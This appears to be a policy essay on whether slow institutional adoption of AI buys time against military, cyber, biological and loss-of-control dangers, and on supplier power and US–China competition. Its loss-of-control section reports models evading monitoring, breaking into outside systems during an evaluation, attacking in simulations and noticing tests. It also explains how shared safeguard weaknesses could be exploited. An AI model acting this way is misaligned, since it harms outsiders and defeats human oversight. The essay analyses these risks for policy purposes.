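Both forecasts have therefore been more accurate about AI than about governments. This gives more support to the claim that companies can speed up their own research, which depends mostly on technology, than to the claim that a crisis will make states act in time, which depends on politicians.

### What the two camps agree on

Members of both camps, including Kokotajlo, Lifland, Narayanan and Kapoor, published a joint article in *Asterisk* in 2025. They agreed that AI would be a normal technology until the arrival of "strong AGI", meaning very roughly an AI that can do people's jobs as flexibly as people can. The forecasters don't claim that today's chatbots will transform an army by themselves. Both sides also agreed that strong AGI wouldn't be normal if companies developed and deployed it in the near future, and Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that slow institutions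 would keep it under control. They disagree mainly about how soon strong AGI could arrive. In 2025 both sides accepted that it might not come this decade, but the AI Futures Project now thinks such a delay unlikely.

They also agreed on a surprising amount of policy. Both sides thought governments should build the expertise to follow what AI companies are doing, and that companies should be more transparent. They also thought that spreading AI through the economy was generally good, and that a secret intelligence explosion inside a company would be bad.

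They also agreed that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend, and that AI therefore shouldn't make important decisions or control critical systems. An army could adopt AI fastest by taking people out of the loop, which would save the months that training and oversight require, but both camps think this would be a mistake with anything like today's AI. An army that follows their advice will have to keep people in the loop and give them time to learn.

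## Which dangers would not wait for institutions to adopt AI?

An army that takes ten years to field autonomous weapons also has ten years before those weapons can go wrong. Slow adoption can therefore look like a safety margin. The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI does harm through its use in the world. A model that nobody uses harms nobody.
2. Uses with serious consequences spread slowly.
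3. So society has time to notice the dangers and adapt to them.

Slow adoption of AI would delay a danger only if whoever would do the harm is slow to adopt it. The second premise, that adoption is slow, is plausible for hospitals, factories and ministries. But ransomware gangs have no procurement rules to delay them, and AI companies start using their models before anyone else can buy them.

Narayanan and Kapoor rely on slow diffusion less than some of their readers do. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they explain that they base their argument about jobs on slow diffusion, but their argument about misuse on resilience, meaning defences spread across society instead of a single barrier around the technology.

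How much time slow adoption buys depends on who has to adopt AI before the harm can happen:

| Danger | Who has to adopt AI first | Does slow adoption by governments delay it? |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons and faster escalation | Armed forces | Yes, unless they start to hurry |
| AI-assisted cyberattacks | Attackers | No, and slow defenders are easier targets |
| AI-assisted biological attacks | Attackers, who also need laboratory skills and materials | No, but the laboratory work may |
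| Loss of control over a model | Only the company that built it | No |

### Weapons and escalation

The reassuring argument is strongest for weapons. An autonomous drone can't kill anyone until an armed force has bought and deployed it, and better models do little to speed up most of the steps involved. For *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior national security figures, who often named adoption as the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, compared a military that can't absorb AI to a dinner guest whose jaw is wired shut.

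The same experts worried that AI would leave leaders less time to make decisions in a crisis. Suppose two hostile states each need a day to find targets, plan a strike and get it approved. If one cuts this to an hour, the other has to assume it might get only an hour's warning. It may put its forces on permanent alert or let software order some of the responses, and either step makes a false alarm more dangerous. This doesn't happen while both armies still take a day, so slow adoption does postpone the danger, as does a commander who insists on approving each strike.

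An army that discovers it is behind may try to catch up all at once. Narayanan's slides for his talk on normal technology describe government as balancing hasty adoption against runaway bureaucracy, and faster research makes haste more tempting. The Pentagon's order to field new models within 30 days of release leaves little time to find rare failures. Suppose the military spends all 30 days testing a model on 100 cases a day and sees no serious failure. By the rule of thumb for testing given earlier, those 3,000 trials are enough to be 95% confident that the model fails less than once in 1,000 uses. A model just inside that limit, used 100 times a day, would still fail about every ten days, which is acceptable for drafting memos but not for choosing targets.

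A state's own slowness also doesn't protect it from a faster rival. Pruet and colleagues imagine that from 2030 AI makes submarine-detection technology advance ten times as fast, so that a century of progress happens by 2040. America's twelve new Columbia-class submarines are meant to carry nuclear missiles for decades, and they deter an attack only if enemies can't find them. Before the last one first deployed, detection technology would already be fifty years ahead of what planners expected by the end of that submarine's service life. The tenfold speed-up is their assumption, not a forecast, and a rival would still have to build the sensors and spread them through the ocean, which is also slow. But this work might take ten years, and the United States can't replace its submarines that quickly.

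Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory make the same point more generally, according to Help Net Security's *Los Alamos researchers warn AI may upend national security*. They argue that defence planning depends on weapons development keeping pace with scientific progress, and that AI speeds up only the science. Both papers come from organisations that stand to gain from the alarm, since OpenAI sells models to governments and the Los Alamos researchers want national laboratories to get a large new computing facility. But the mismatch is real for anything with a service life of 30 or 50 years, even if AI speeds up military science by much less than ten times.

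### Cybersecurity as a test case

Attackers can adopt AI much faster than the organisations they attack. They don't need a contract, a security review or a legal review, and they usually lose very little when an attempt fails. Cybersecurity is the best field for checking whether this matters, because by late 2026 there was evidence on what models could do, what attackers did with them and how well defenders were coping.

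The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, runs simulated company networks for models to break into. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network. The institute's hardest network so far, Zero Energy, has stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports December results in which the two OpenAI models broke into it without human help in every run they completed. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time.

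Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The network had taken five months to design, build and secure, with help from a security firm and a design review by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The institute's chief executive said they had expected the network to hold much longer. Its staff also saw the models form hypotheses, run experiments and build their own tools, which they hadn't seen in earlier tests of this kind.

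The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do with them. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. Real defenders might have noticed an intruder well before the 15 hours were up. Twelve successes on one network also don't show how well the model would do on others. But the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is still informative, because that model failed on the same network. An attacker also wouldn't need to succeed every time, since another attempt would cost $168.

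The attacks that organisations actually face are much less sophisticated. *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) on 24 November 2026, describes a wave of attacks using "agentic offensive frameworks", programs that direct AI agents to look for weaknesses. Security testers originally developed them to check their clients' systems. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC has seen this rise since September. Attackers combine the frameworks with cheap open models, which anyone can download and run, or with illegally resold access to closed ones. They reportedly used one framework in a break-in at the European Commission in October.

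According to the NCSC, these attacks exploited no new weaknesses, and good security practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The frameworks are also noisy enough for defenders to detect easily, at least for now. This is good evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's view that ordinary defences still work. But many institutions still don't follow good practice, although they have known about it for years. A forgotten password or an unprotected connection used to be a small risk because nobody was likely to come across it, but an agent can now find it in minutes.

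### Finding flaws and fixing them

AI is also helping people find and fix software flaws faster than ever, according to Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) gives Horne's figures from early November. Major technology providers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and developers had patched more than a thousand in a month in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system. Experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, although Horne warned that incidents might soon rise sharply.

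Attackers have had little time to use the most recently discovered flaws. Even if they exploit only a small, steady share of flaws, the number exploited can grow as people discover more. If attackers exploit 1% of the flaws discovered each year, for example, doubling discoveries from 10,000 to 20,000 would raise the number exploited from 100 to 200. The number of victims might not change much, however, because a flaw counts as exploited whether attackers use it once or 10,000 times.

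AI also helps defenders. Fist and colleagues mention Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which uses new models to find and patch flaws before attackers have equally good models. A program has a limited number of serious flaws, so a defender who gets to them first could, in principle, end up with safer software than before AI. But this works only if someone fixes the flaws that AI finds. Suppose AI finds 5,000 flaws and the software's maintainers have time to fix only 200. The other 4,800 stay open to any attacker who gets a similar model.

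A patch protects only the organisations that install it. It can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw that was fixed. An agency that takes three months to install updates could therefore become less safe as its suppliers repair their products faster, until it also installs updates faster.

### How long do defenders have?

If a company restricts access to its best models, most attackers have to wait until an open model catches up. In July 2026, the AI Security Institute estimated that leading open models were four to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute regards this gap as time for defenders to prepare, since those with access to the strongest closed models can act first, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

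OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the gap stays the same, open models will match it between about March and June 2027. The AI Security Institute warns that its estimate doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps of April 2026. Open models might take longer to catch up, particularly if automated research speeds up the leading American companies more than the developers of open models. Faster research could therefore give defenders more months to prepare, but each month would bring more new capability to prepare for.

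An attacker who is six months behind the frontier is a year ahead of an agency that is 18 months behind, and faster progress makes that year a bigger advantage. The gap would be more alarming if defence depended on AI, but most defence still consists of installing updates, removing old accounts and making staff use more than a password to log in, which an agency can do without any AI.

Defending networks will be harder if attackers start to use models that find new ways in, as GPT-6.2 Astra did in the simulation. *One does not simply defend agentically*, from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns that defenders can't use AI in the same way as attackers. One reason is that defenders' mistakes can do more harm. An attacker's agent that makes a thousand wrong guesses wastes some computing time, but a defensive agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's network causes the same disruption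 as a successful attack. Organisations therefore have good reason to test defensive AI carefully. David Chismon, a senior NCSC technologist, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term because autonomous defences aren't mature enough to rely on.

Cybersecurity is therefore a counterexample to the claim that institutions will have time because they adopt AI slowly. Attacks increased within months of models improving. The damage so far doesn't suggest that catastrophe is near, and most of it was avoidable, but to avoid it institutions have to do routine work faster than they are used to.

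### Biology and the limits of advice

A biological attack could do far more harm than a cyberattack, and defences against it are much slower. Fist and colleagues call a field "offence-dominant" if people can't develop or deploy defences in time against new threats. They think AI might keep cybersecurity favourable to defenders, but that biological vulnerabilities are much harder to fix. A software company can send out a fix overnight, whereas a vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and administered.

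Fist and colleagues cite some worrying results. Models have designed working genomes for viruses, and in one test they answered questions about laboratory problems significantly better than human virologists did. These results would suggest that the danger has already arrived if attackers needed only good advice.

The best experiment on whether advice is enough suggests that it isn't. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from AI models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. Answering a question about laboratory work seems quite different from getting a beginner to do the work, much as passing the bar exam is different from practising law, an example Narayanan often uses. Laboratory work also takes practical skill, and a chatbot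 can't see when a beginner's technique is poor.

The trial supports the reassuring argument, because even attackers face slow steps outside the model. But a trial of this size can miss a modest benefit, so AI may still have helped a little. The participants were also novices, and a trained biologist who lacks one piece of specialist knowledge might gain more. Most importantly, the trial used models from mid-2025, so it can't show how useful the models of December 2026 would be. In cybersecurity, AI went from its first success against a weak network to repeated success against a strong one in only eight months of 2026. Progress in biology may not be as fast, since practice in a laboratory is slower than practice on a computer.

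Experiments of this kind take so long to set up, run and analyse that companies will usually have replaced the tested models by the time the results are ready, and faster AI research makes this worse.

### When the model is already at work

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its makers' wishes and they can't reliably stop or correct it. It could happen even if the system had no customers. There is an argument that automated research makes it more likely.

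Companies train models towards goals but can't yet be sure which goals a model ends up with. A company that uses these models to automate its research gives them access to its code, its computers and eventually the training of their successors. A model with the wrong goals could use that access to hide its behaviour, weaken monitoring or pass its goals on to the next model. Faster research leaves people less time to check each model before the next one replaces it, and competition discourages companies from slowing down. Serious harm could therefore begin inside a company before anyone else can use its best model.

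Most of these steps are plausible, but the evidence for them varies a lot. Nobody disputes that companies are giving models more and more of their research. Fist and colleagues say that companies already have trouble monitoring and controlling new models, but that it is more speculative that a harmful model could be fully in charge of developing its successors.

In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into another company's systems during a security evaluation, so a model can harm outsiders before any institution has adopted it. This is strong evidence against the first premise of the reassuring argument, at least if "use in the world" means use by customers. It is much weaker evidence that models will try to take power from people, because a model can break rules to do well on a test without having any larger plan.

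Later test results were mixed. In September, the AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In October, the institute replayed a scenario in which Claude Mythos 5 had attacked a real software project, and newer Claude models attacked less. But they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much their behaviour had improved.

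Deterrence might also fail against a model that escaped control. The Los Alamos researchers point out that deterrence works on adversaries who perceive a threat and respond to it, and an AI might do neither. Much of existing military strategy might therefore not apply.

### Capability is not power

Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a model can be brilliant at planning and still have little power, because people and organisations decide what it can access. They expect companies to give AI important responsibilities only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. A system that misinterpreted simple instructions in dangerous ways would fail long before anyone put it in charge of something critical.

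Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep control with fairly ordinary methods, such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and limits on what a system may access. Many of these are familiar from fields such as cybersecurity and engineering, and none requires a model to have good goals. Similarly, a bank doesn't need to know whether a clerk is honest if two people have to approve every large payment.

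An AI's capability is different from its power, and people who predict disaster sometimes overlook this. A model without access to money, weapons or the internet is far less dangerous than the same model with all three, which is a good reason for armies to be careful about what they connect AI to. The distinction is less reassuring about AI companies, because automating research requires giving the model power. An AI that runs experiments needs permission to write code and use large numbers of chips, and one that trains its successor needs more. Companies have a strong incentive to grant this permission, since an automated researcher loses much of its speed if a person must approve each step.

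The expectation that AI will have to earn trust gradually also has a weakness. A clumsy model would fail early, as Narayanan and Kapoor say, but a model that recognised tests could pass them and behave differently afterwards. The Claude models that said they were being tested show that this is plausible, although noticing a test is different from deliberately deceiving the tester. *AI is not normal technology*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, accepts that AI will spread slowly but disputes that people can control it without technical breakthroughs. The two views are consistent, because how fast hospitals adopt a model doesn't affect whether its maker can control it.

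How much we can trust ordinary safeguards depends largely on whether they fail independently. Suppose a company has three safeguards and each catches 90% of harmful actions. If their failures are independent, only one harmful action in 1,000 gets past all three. If all three can fail for the same reason, for example because an AI model has learned what the monitors detect, as many as one in ten could get through. Engineers can often treat the failures of valves and switches as roughly independent, but that assumption is much less safe when a model can search for a weakness the safeguards share.

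Still, the July incident doesn't prove that ordinary safeguards can't work. OpenAI may have used too few of them. Narayanan and Kapoor could then reasonably say that the remedy is better security, not a new science of alignment. A company also has advantages that Zero Energy's designers didn't give their network. It owns the machines the model runs on, can record everything the model does, and can have people watching, ready to shut it down. With today's models, a careful company could probably keep control in this way.

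It is harder to say whether that will stay true, because automated research could improve the safeguards as well as the models. But AI makes the fastest progress on work that is easy to score. A company can measure within hours whether a change made its training code run faster, but it can't easily measure whether its monitors would catch a model more capable than any it has tested, especially one trying to avoid being caught. Research on control is therefore likely to speed up less.

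## Who would gain power if the gap widened?

A widening gap would give power to whoever has better AI than their rivals and can put it to use. Within the United States, the companies that build frontier models are in the best position to gain power, although the government has strong powers to stop them. Which country would gain the most is harder to predict, because the country with the best models may not be the one whose military uses them best.

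### What a company could do with a model nobody else has

A company could use a new model internally to look for flaws in other people's software or plan a lobbying campaign while the government is still using an older one. The company's lead is larger the longer it keeps each model to itself and the faster its research goes.

Officials also can't judge a model they don't know about. Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies on Mythos before making it available outside the company in April 2026, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The government had some warning only because the company chose to give it.

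Officials may get less out of the same models than people outside government do, so the gap may not depend only on who has the best model. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), one official said that 20 minutes with Claude at home achieved as much as four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil didn't let this official build agents or connect the AI to an inbox. The time comparison is one person's impression.

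Vaintrob worries that companies could turn such advantages into political power. They could spend their profits on AI-assisted lobbying, or use their position as suppliers to escape oversight. Agencies might also come to rely on systems that someone had secretly designed to favour a particular agenda. She adds that power could shift within the government even if no department plans it, because departments that use AI well can take on more work and responsibility. When she wrote in 2025, the Pentagon accounted for 70 to 90% of federal AI contracts. If that continues, the armed forces and the president who commands them could gain power at the expense of Congress and the courts.

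These are predictions, and the government still has far more coercive power than any company. It can refuse to buy a company's products, restrict their export and, under the Defense Production Act, compel the company to supply them. In June 2026 it lifted restrictions on Anthropic's newest models that had lasted for weeks. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) linked the restrictions to fears about cybersecurity. A company that depends on enormous data centres can't hide from the state or move abroad quickly.

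But officials have to know when to use these powers. Restricting exports also doesn't by itself stop a company from using a model in its own research, so it could widen the gap between the company and everyone else.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American defence and intelligence agencies began to use Claude in 2024. By January 2026 the Pentagon's terms allowed it to use Claude for offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. When Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil in autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked for the right to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably, and that existing law didn't anticipate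 the surveillance that AI makes possible.

The Pentagon replied that a supplier shouldn't have a veto over lawful military decisions. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) makes the practical case that commanders can't plan with confidence if the supplier of a critical system reserves control over how they use it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in a court declaration that Anthropic's leaders had suggested in one meeting that the military call the company in real time to request an exception. No commander would want to depend on such a call during an operation.

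On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either designate it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated the company as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products and gave departments like the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and said that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March.

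Less than a day after the announcement, the military reportedly used Claude at the start of its operations against Iran. According to McNamee, sources told the *Washington Post* that Claude was helping to select and prioritise targets as part of Maven, and that the military would keep using it until a replacement was ready. Other parts of the government were also inconsistent. On 4 March Michael emailed Anthropic about a new contract, writing "I think we are very close here". In April the National Security Agency reportedly began to use Mythos. In *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*, Curi (2026) reports that the administration was still divided in September, when the Pentagon reaffirmed its ban despite comments by the commerce secretary.

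Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly for the company. The law in that case defines a supply chain risk as the danger that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model. The judge found that officials had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising them, though she said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

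On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label under the other law. It found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). The majority thought balancing the risks of a new technology was part of the defence secretary's job (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the request was still pending in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

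Whatever the courts decide, the Pentagon has already changed suppliers. On 10 September Michael said about 90% of the classified work had moved to other companies' models, and that Maven had switched months earlier. In October the technology chief of Palantir, which supplies Maven, said the military had already replaced Claude with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Both men had reasons to say the change went well, and neither gave figures on how the new models performed.

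### How much power does a supplier have?

The Pentagon took about seven months to remove a model deeply built into its systems, which was slightly longer than the 180 days it had allowed itself but quick by its standards. It could move that quickly because other companies had models of similar quality. Michael told Vincent that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, since the leading company might change every month.

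The Pentagon's decision would have been much harder if automated research had put Anthropic a year ahead of its competitors. At 29 points of progress a year, the Pentagon would have lost 29 points of capability by switching to the next best model. Officials might then have accepted the two limits, or used the Defense Production Act instead of just threatening to. A supplier's bargaining power depends heavily on its lead over the next best supplier, so a government has good reason to worry if one company's research speeds up much more than the others'.

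In this case, the court also found it undisputed that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once it is on military systems, although Michael had warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war. Anthropic can't see what soldiers ask the model either, so it had no technical means of enforcing the contract's limits on use.

An AI supplier that falls out with an army can still withhold its next model. The army's existing model keeps working as well as before, but the faster research goes, the sooner that model falls far behind newer ones.

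A government could probably force a company to hand over a finished model, but it would struggle to make unwilling researchers build a good successor. Full automation of AI research might change this, because whoever controlled the models and chips would no longer need the researchers.

### How far behind is China?

The United States leads in research, but probably only by months. The AI Security Institute estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks, or about 10 to 17 points at 29 points a year. Because the best open models are Chinese, this lag is a guide to China's position, but only a rough one. Chinese companies may have better unreleased models, and their lag may be longer in other fields.

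The American lead in computing power looks larger. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's site is one of the largest AI data centres in China, and Colossus 2 is the largest in the world. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. The estimate compares two sites, not the total computing power of the two countries.

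A shortage of chips would hold China back in two ways. Its companies could run fewer experiments, which limits how much they gain from automating research, and its army could run fewer copies of whatever model resulted. Stealing an American model would not solve either problem, because China would still be short of chips.

Adoption is the hardest part to compare, because China's armed forces reveal little about how they use AI, so researchers mostly study their purchases. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), a CSET report by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy, searched more than 66,000 Chinese military procurement records from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. It estimated that the armed forces were spending more than $1.6 billion a year on AI. The purchases included software for analysing intelligence, recognising targets and predicting when equipment would need repairs.

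*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (2025), by Cole McFaul, Sam Bresnick and Daniel Chou, also for CSET, examined 2,857 notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. State-owned arms makers still led, but newer private companies and civilian universities were also winning work. The Chinese military can therefore draw on civilian AI, much as the Pentagon does. The two totals don't show how fast the Chinese military's purchases grew, because the studies collected different kinds of records.

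A contract also doesn't show that soldiers use the product. Bresnick read dozens of Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024) and found that defence experts in China worried about poor data, inadequate sensors and networks, and whether commanders could trust AI. American officers have many of the same complaints. The Chinese experts may have exaggerated the problems to attract funding, but they had little reason to invent them.

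China's leaders don't have to persuade an independent legislature to retire an old drone, which should help them adopt AI faster. But their forces haven't fought a major war since 1979, and war has done more than anything else to speed up adoption in Ukraine. None of the three CSET studies measures an adoption delay, and they don't give a good reason to think that China's armed forces adopt AI much faster or much more slowly than America's.

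### Can a country behind in research lead in use?

A country that is behind in research can still have the more advanced army if it saves more time on adoption than it loses in research. Suppose that an American force takes 18 months to adopt a frontier model. The table adds China's research lag to various adoption delays, all of them invented:

| China's research lag | China's adoption delay | Total delay | Compared with the American force |
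|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 9 months | 15 months | 3 months ahead |
| 6 months | 18 months | 24 months | 6 months behind |
| 12 months | 9 months | 21 months | 3 months behind |
| None, after a theft | 18 months | 18 months | Level |

The research lag is only about six months, so the first row is quite possible. Some armed forces can take years longer than others to build software into their operations, and a decade or more longer to change how they fight. Differences in adoption could therefore easily outweigh the American lead in research at present. This fits Ding's view that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it.

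Automated research could change this, because quick adoption can make up for a small, steady research lag but not for one that keeps growing. In the first row, suppose that both countries' models have been improving at 29 points a year, and then a chip shortage cuts Chinese progress to 15. The Chinese force stays ahead for the next nine months because it is still adopting models that existed before the shortage. About six months after that, the American force overtakes it, even though neither side has changed its adoption delay.

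The calculation assumes that each military has one AI system and one delay. But China might lead in small drones, which it can make in enormous numbers, while the United States leads in cyber operations. A single ranking of the two countries would hide the differences that matter most in a war.

### Could a sudden lead win a war?

In RAND's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), Jim Mitre and Joel Predd first consider the most extreme possibility, that advanced AI might suddenly produce a "wonder weapon" that gives whoever has it a decisive advantage. Their example is a cyberattack so effective that the victim can't retaliate. But they point out that new technology has rarely had such an immediate effect, and that an institution's ability to adopt a technology usually matters more than getting it first.

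The atomic bomb is an exception, because the United States didn't have to reorganise its air force to use it against Japan. A small, specially trained unit could drop it from modified B-29s. A weapon can therefore bypass slow adoption if an existing force can deliver it. But although the United States was the only country with the bomb for four years, it couldn't stop the Soviet Union from dominating eastern Europe.

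Cyber operations are the most likely place for something similar. Large states already have military hackers, and a better model could reach them within days. In the British test, a typical break-in by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, and at that rate attempting 1,000 similar networks would cost about $168,000. In conventional war, by contrast, an army that wants to fight with autonomous drones needs factories, ammunition, maintenance crews and commanders who have practised with them, and even a brilliant new design wouldn't provide these within days.

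But breaking into networks is much easier than winning a war. Many military systems aren't connected to the internet, and an attacker can't rehearse on the real ones without risking discovery. An attack meant to prevent retaliation also has to work almost everywhere. If the attacker has to disable 100 separate systems and has a 99% chance with each, the chance of disabling all of them is:

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

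Few leaders would accept those odds against a nuclear power, since a single surviving submarine could destroy many cities. But the calculation assumes the 100 attempts are independent. If all the systems shared a flaw that only the attacker's AI had found, the chance of complete success could be much higher.

The damage from a cyberattack also tends to be temporary, because engineers can restore systems from backups and close the flaw. To turn a few days of confusion into a lasting gain, the attacker needs ships, aircraft or troops that are ready to move, and these are subject to the usual delays. The most plausible military use of a sudden lead is therefore to help existing forces at the start of a war, for example by disrupting communications during an invasion, which could still decide a short war.

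If AI became far more capable than people, it might find a better strategy that nobody has thought of. Pruet and colleagues say the important unknowns include when AI will surpass people at devising strategy and how much it will speed up militarily useful science. Past wars are a weak guide to either, so a decisive lead remains possible, though it is unlikely on current evidence.

### Could fear of a lead cause an attack?

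A rival that expects to be defenceless in two years has a reason to act now, even if its fear is mistaken. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, an AI executive, base a theory of deterrence on this incentive in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that a state close to building superintelligence would threaten every other state, because it might either dominate them or lose control of its AI. Rivals would therefore sabotage the project. They could begin with spying and covert tampering, then launch cyberattacks against data centres, and finally bomb them. In this theory, every state would expect such sabotage, so none would race for superintelligence.

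The proposal is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A rough way to express the rival's decision is that it attacks if:

p × q × L > C

Here p is the probability the rival assigns to the leader gaining a decisive advantage, q is the chance that sabotage would prevent this, L is how much the rival would lose if it happened, and C is the harm to the rival from attacking, including any retaliation. If L is 100, C is 5 and q is one half, the rival attacks whenever p is above 10%.

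Whether a rival attacks depends on what it believes. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right and a research lead would take decades to change the balance of power, a government that had read *AI 2027* and gave it a 15% chance of being right would attack. Leaders who boast that their country is about to win the AI race make an attack more likely. Evidence that armies adopt AI slowly might make one less likely, because a worried rival would think it had more time to catch up.

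The main objection to the theory is that rivals can't tell when to attack. A country that wants to build a nuclear bomb needs unusual facilities, which spies and satellites have some chance of finding, but a company automating its research can use the same data centres that run its chatbots. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could only roughly estimate how much research there had accelerated. A foreign government would usually know much less, so it might start a war over an ordinary product launch, or wait until the rival's AI was capable enough to defend itself.

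Sabotage might also achieve very little. A company can keep copies of its models and code in several places, so destroying one data centre might delay it by only a few months. If q is 5% instead of 50%, the rival in the example has no reason to attack, even if it is certain the leader will win. The threat of sabotage then deters the leader only if the leader wrongly thinks sabotage would work.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states make clear what they would attack, put data centres far from cities and allow inspections. These measures would reduce the danger of miscalculation, but inspections require considerable cooperation between countries that are threatening to attack each other. Their account of why a rival might attack is more convincing than their hope that the result would be stable.

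Attacks can also make a rival try harder. After Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear weapons programme and made it secret. A country that lost a data centre might likewise build the next one underground, where foreign inspectors would find it even harder to learn how close the country was to superintelligence.

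## How could governments narrow the gap?

A government can narrow its capability gap by adopting AI faster or by slowing AI research. Finding out about new models sooner also gives it a head start. It can also strengthen the defences that someone with better AI would have to get past, even if the gap stays the same.

The table applies each approach to an agency with an 18-month delay while progress runs at 29 points a year. The sizes of the changes are invented.

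| Measure | Capability gap |
|---|---|
| None | 43.5 points |
| Cut the delay by six months | 29 points |
| Slow progress by a quarter | 32.6 points |
| Learn about each model a month sooner and spend the month preparing | 41.1 points |
| Strengthen defences | 43.5 points, but less harm |

### Adopting faster without cutting the tests

Steckler thinks the Pentagon keeps its AI talent too far from the fighting. The Army's new AI officers need graduate-level qualifications, so there will probably be too few of them. Its new robotics technicians won't serve below brigade level, and a brigade has several thousand soldiers. He wants the armed forces to train specialists in-house on the scale they train aviators, and to match drone operators' rank and pay to the difficulty of their work. Soldiers currently have good reason to avoid a career in AI, because those in an Army programme for AI scholars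 have had worse promotion prospects than soldiers in the Army as a whole.

He also wants anonymous channels for soldiers to report failing equipment and outdated doctrine. This is probably his best-value proposal, because it costs very little and might have ended the Army's failed pairing of drones and helicopters years earlier. But it only works if senior officers act on the reports.

His third proposal is to take more risks with suppliers, including small and foreign ones, and to drop whatever fails. In the first phase of a Pentagon drone competition, a Ukrainian company with a British partner scored 99.3 out of 100, more than ten points ahead of the runner-up.

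These reforms deal mainly with culture and integration, so they will be slow. Steckler expects it to take years to convince hundreds of thousands of officers and sergeants that new technology will make them more effective.

Steckler doesn't want to save time by cutting testing. Testing accounts for 21% of the development cost of fixed-wing aircraft, according to a RAND report he cites, which makes it tempting to cut. Two former heads of testing warned that the Pentagon's deep cuts to its testing office in May 2025 could leave troops with "shiny new tools that fail when it matters most". Steckler argues that unready equipment either endangers soldiers or sits unused, so the time saved in testing is lost once the equipment reaches a unit.

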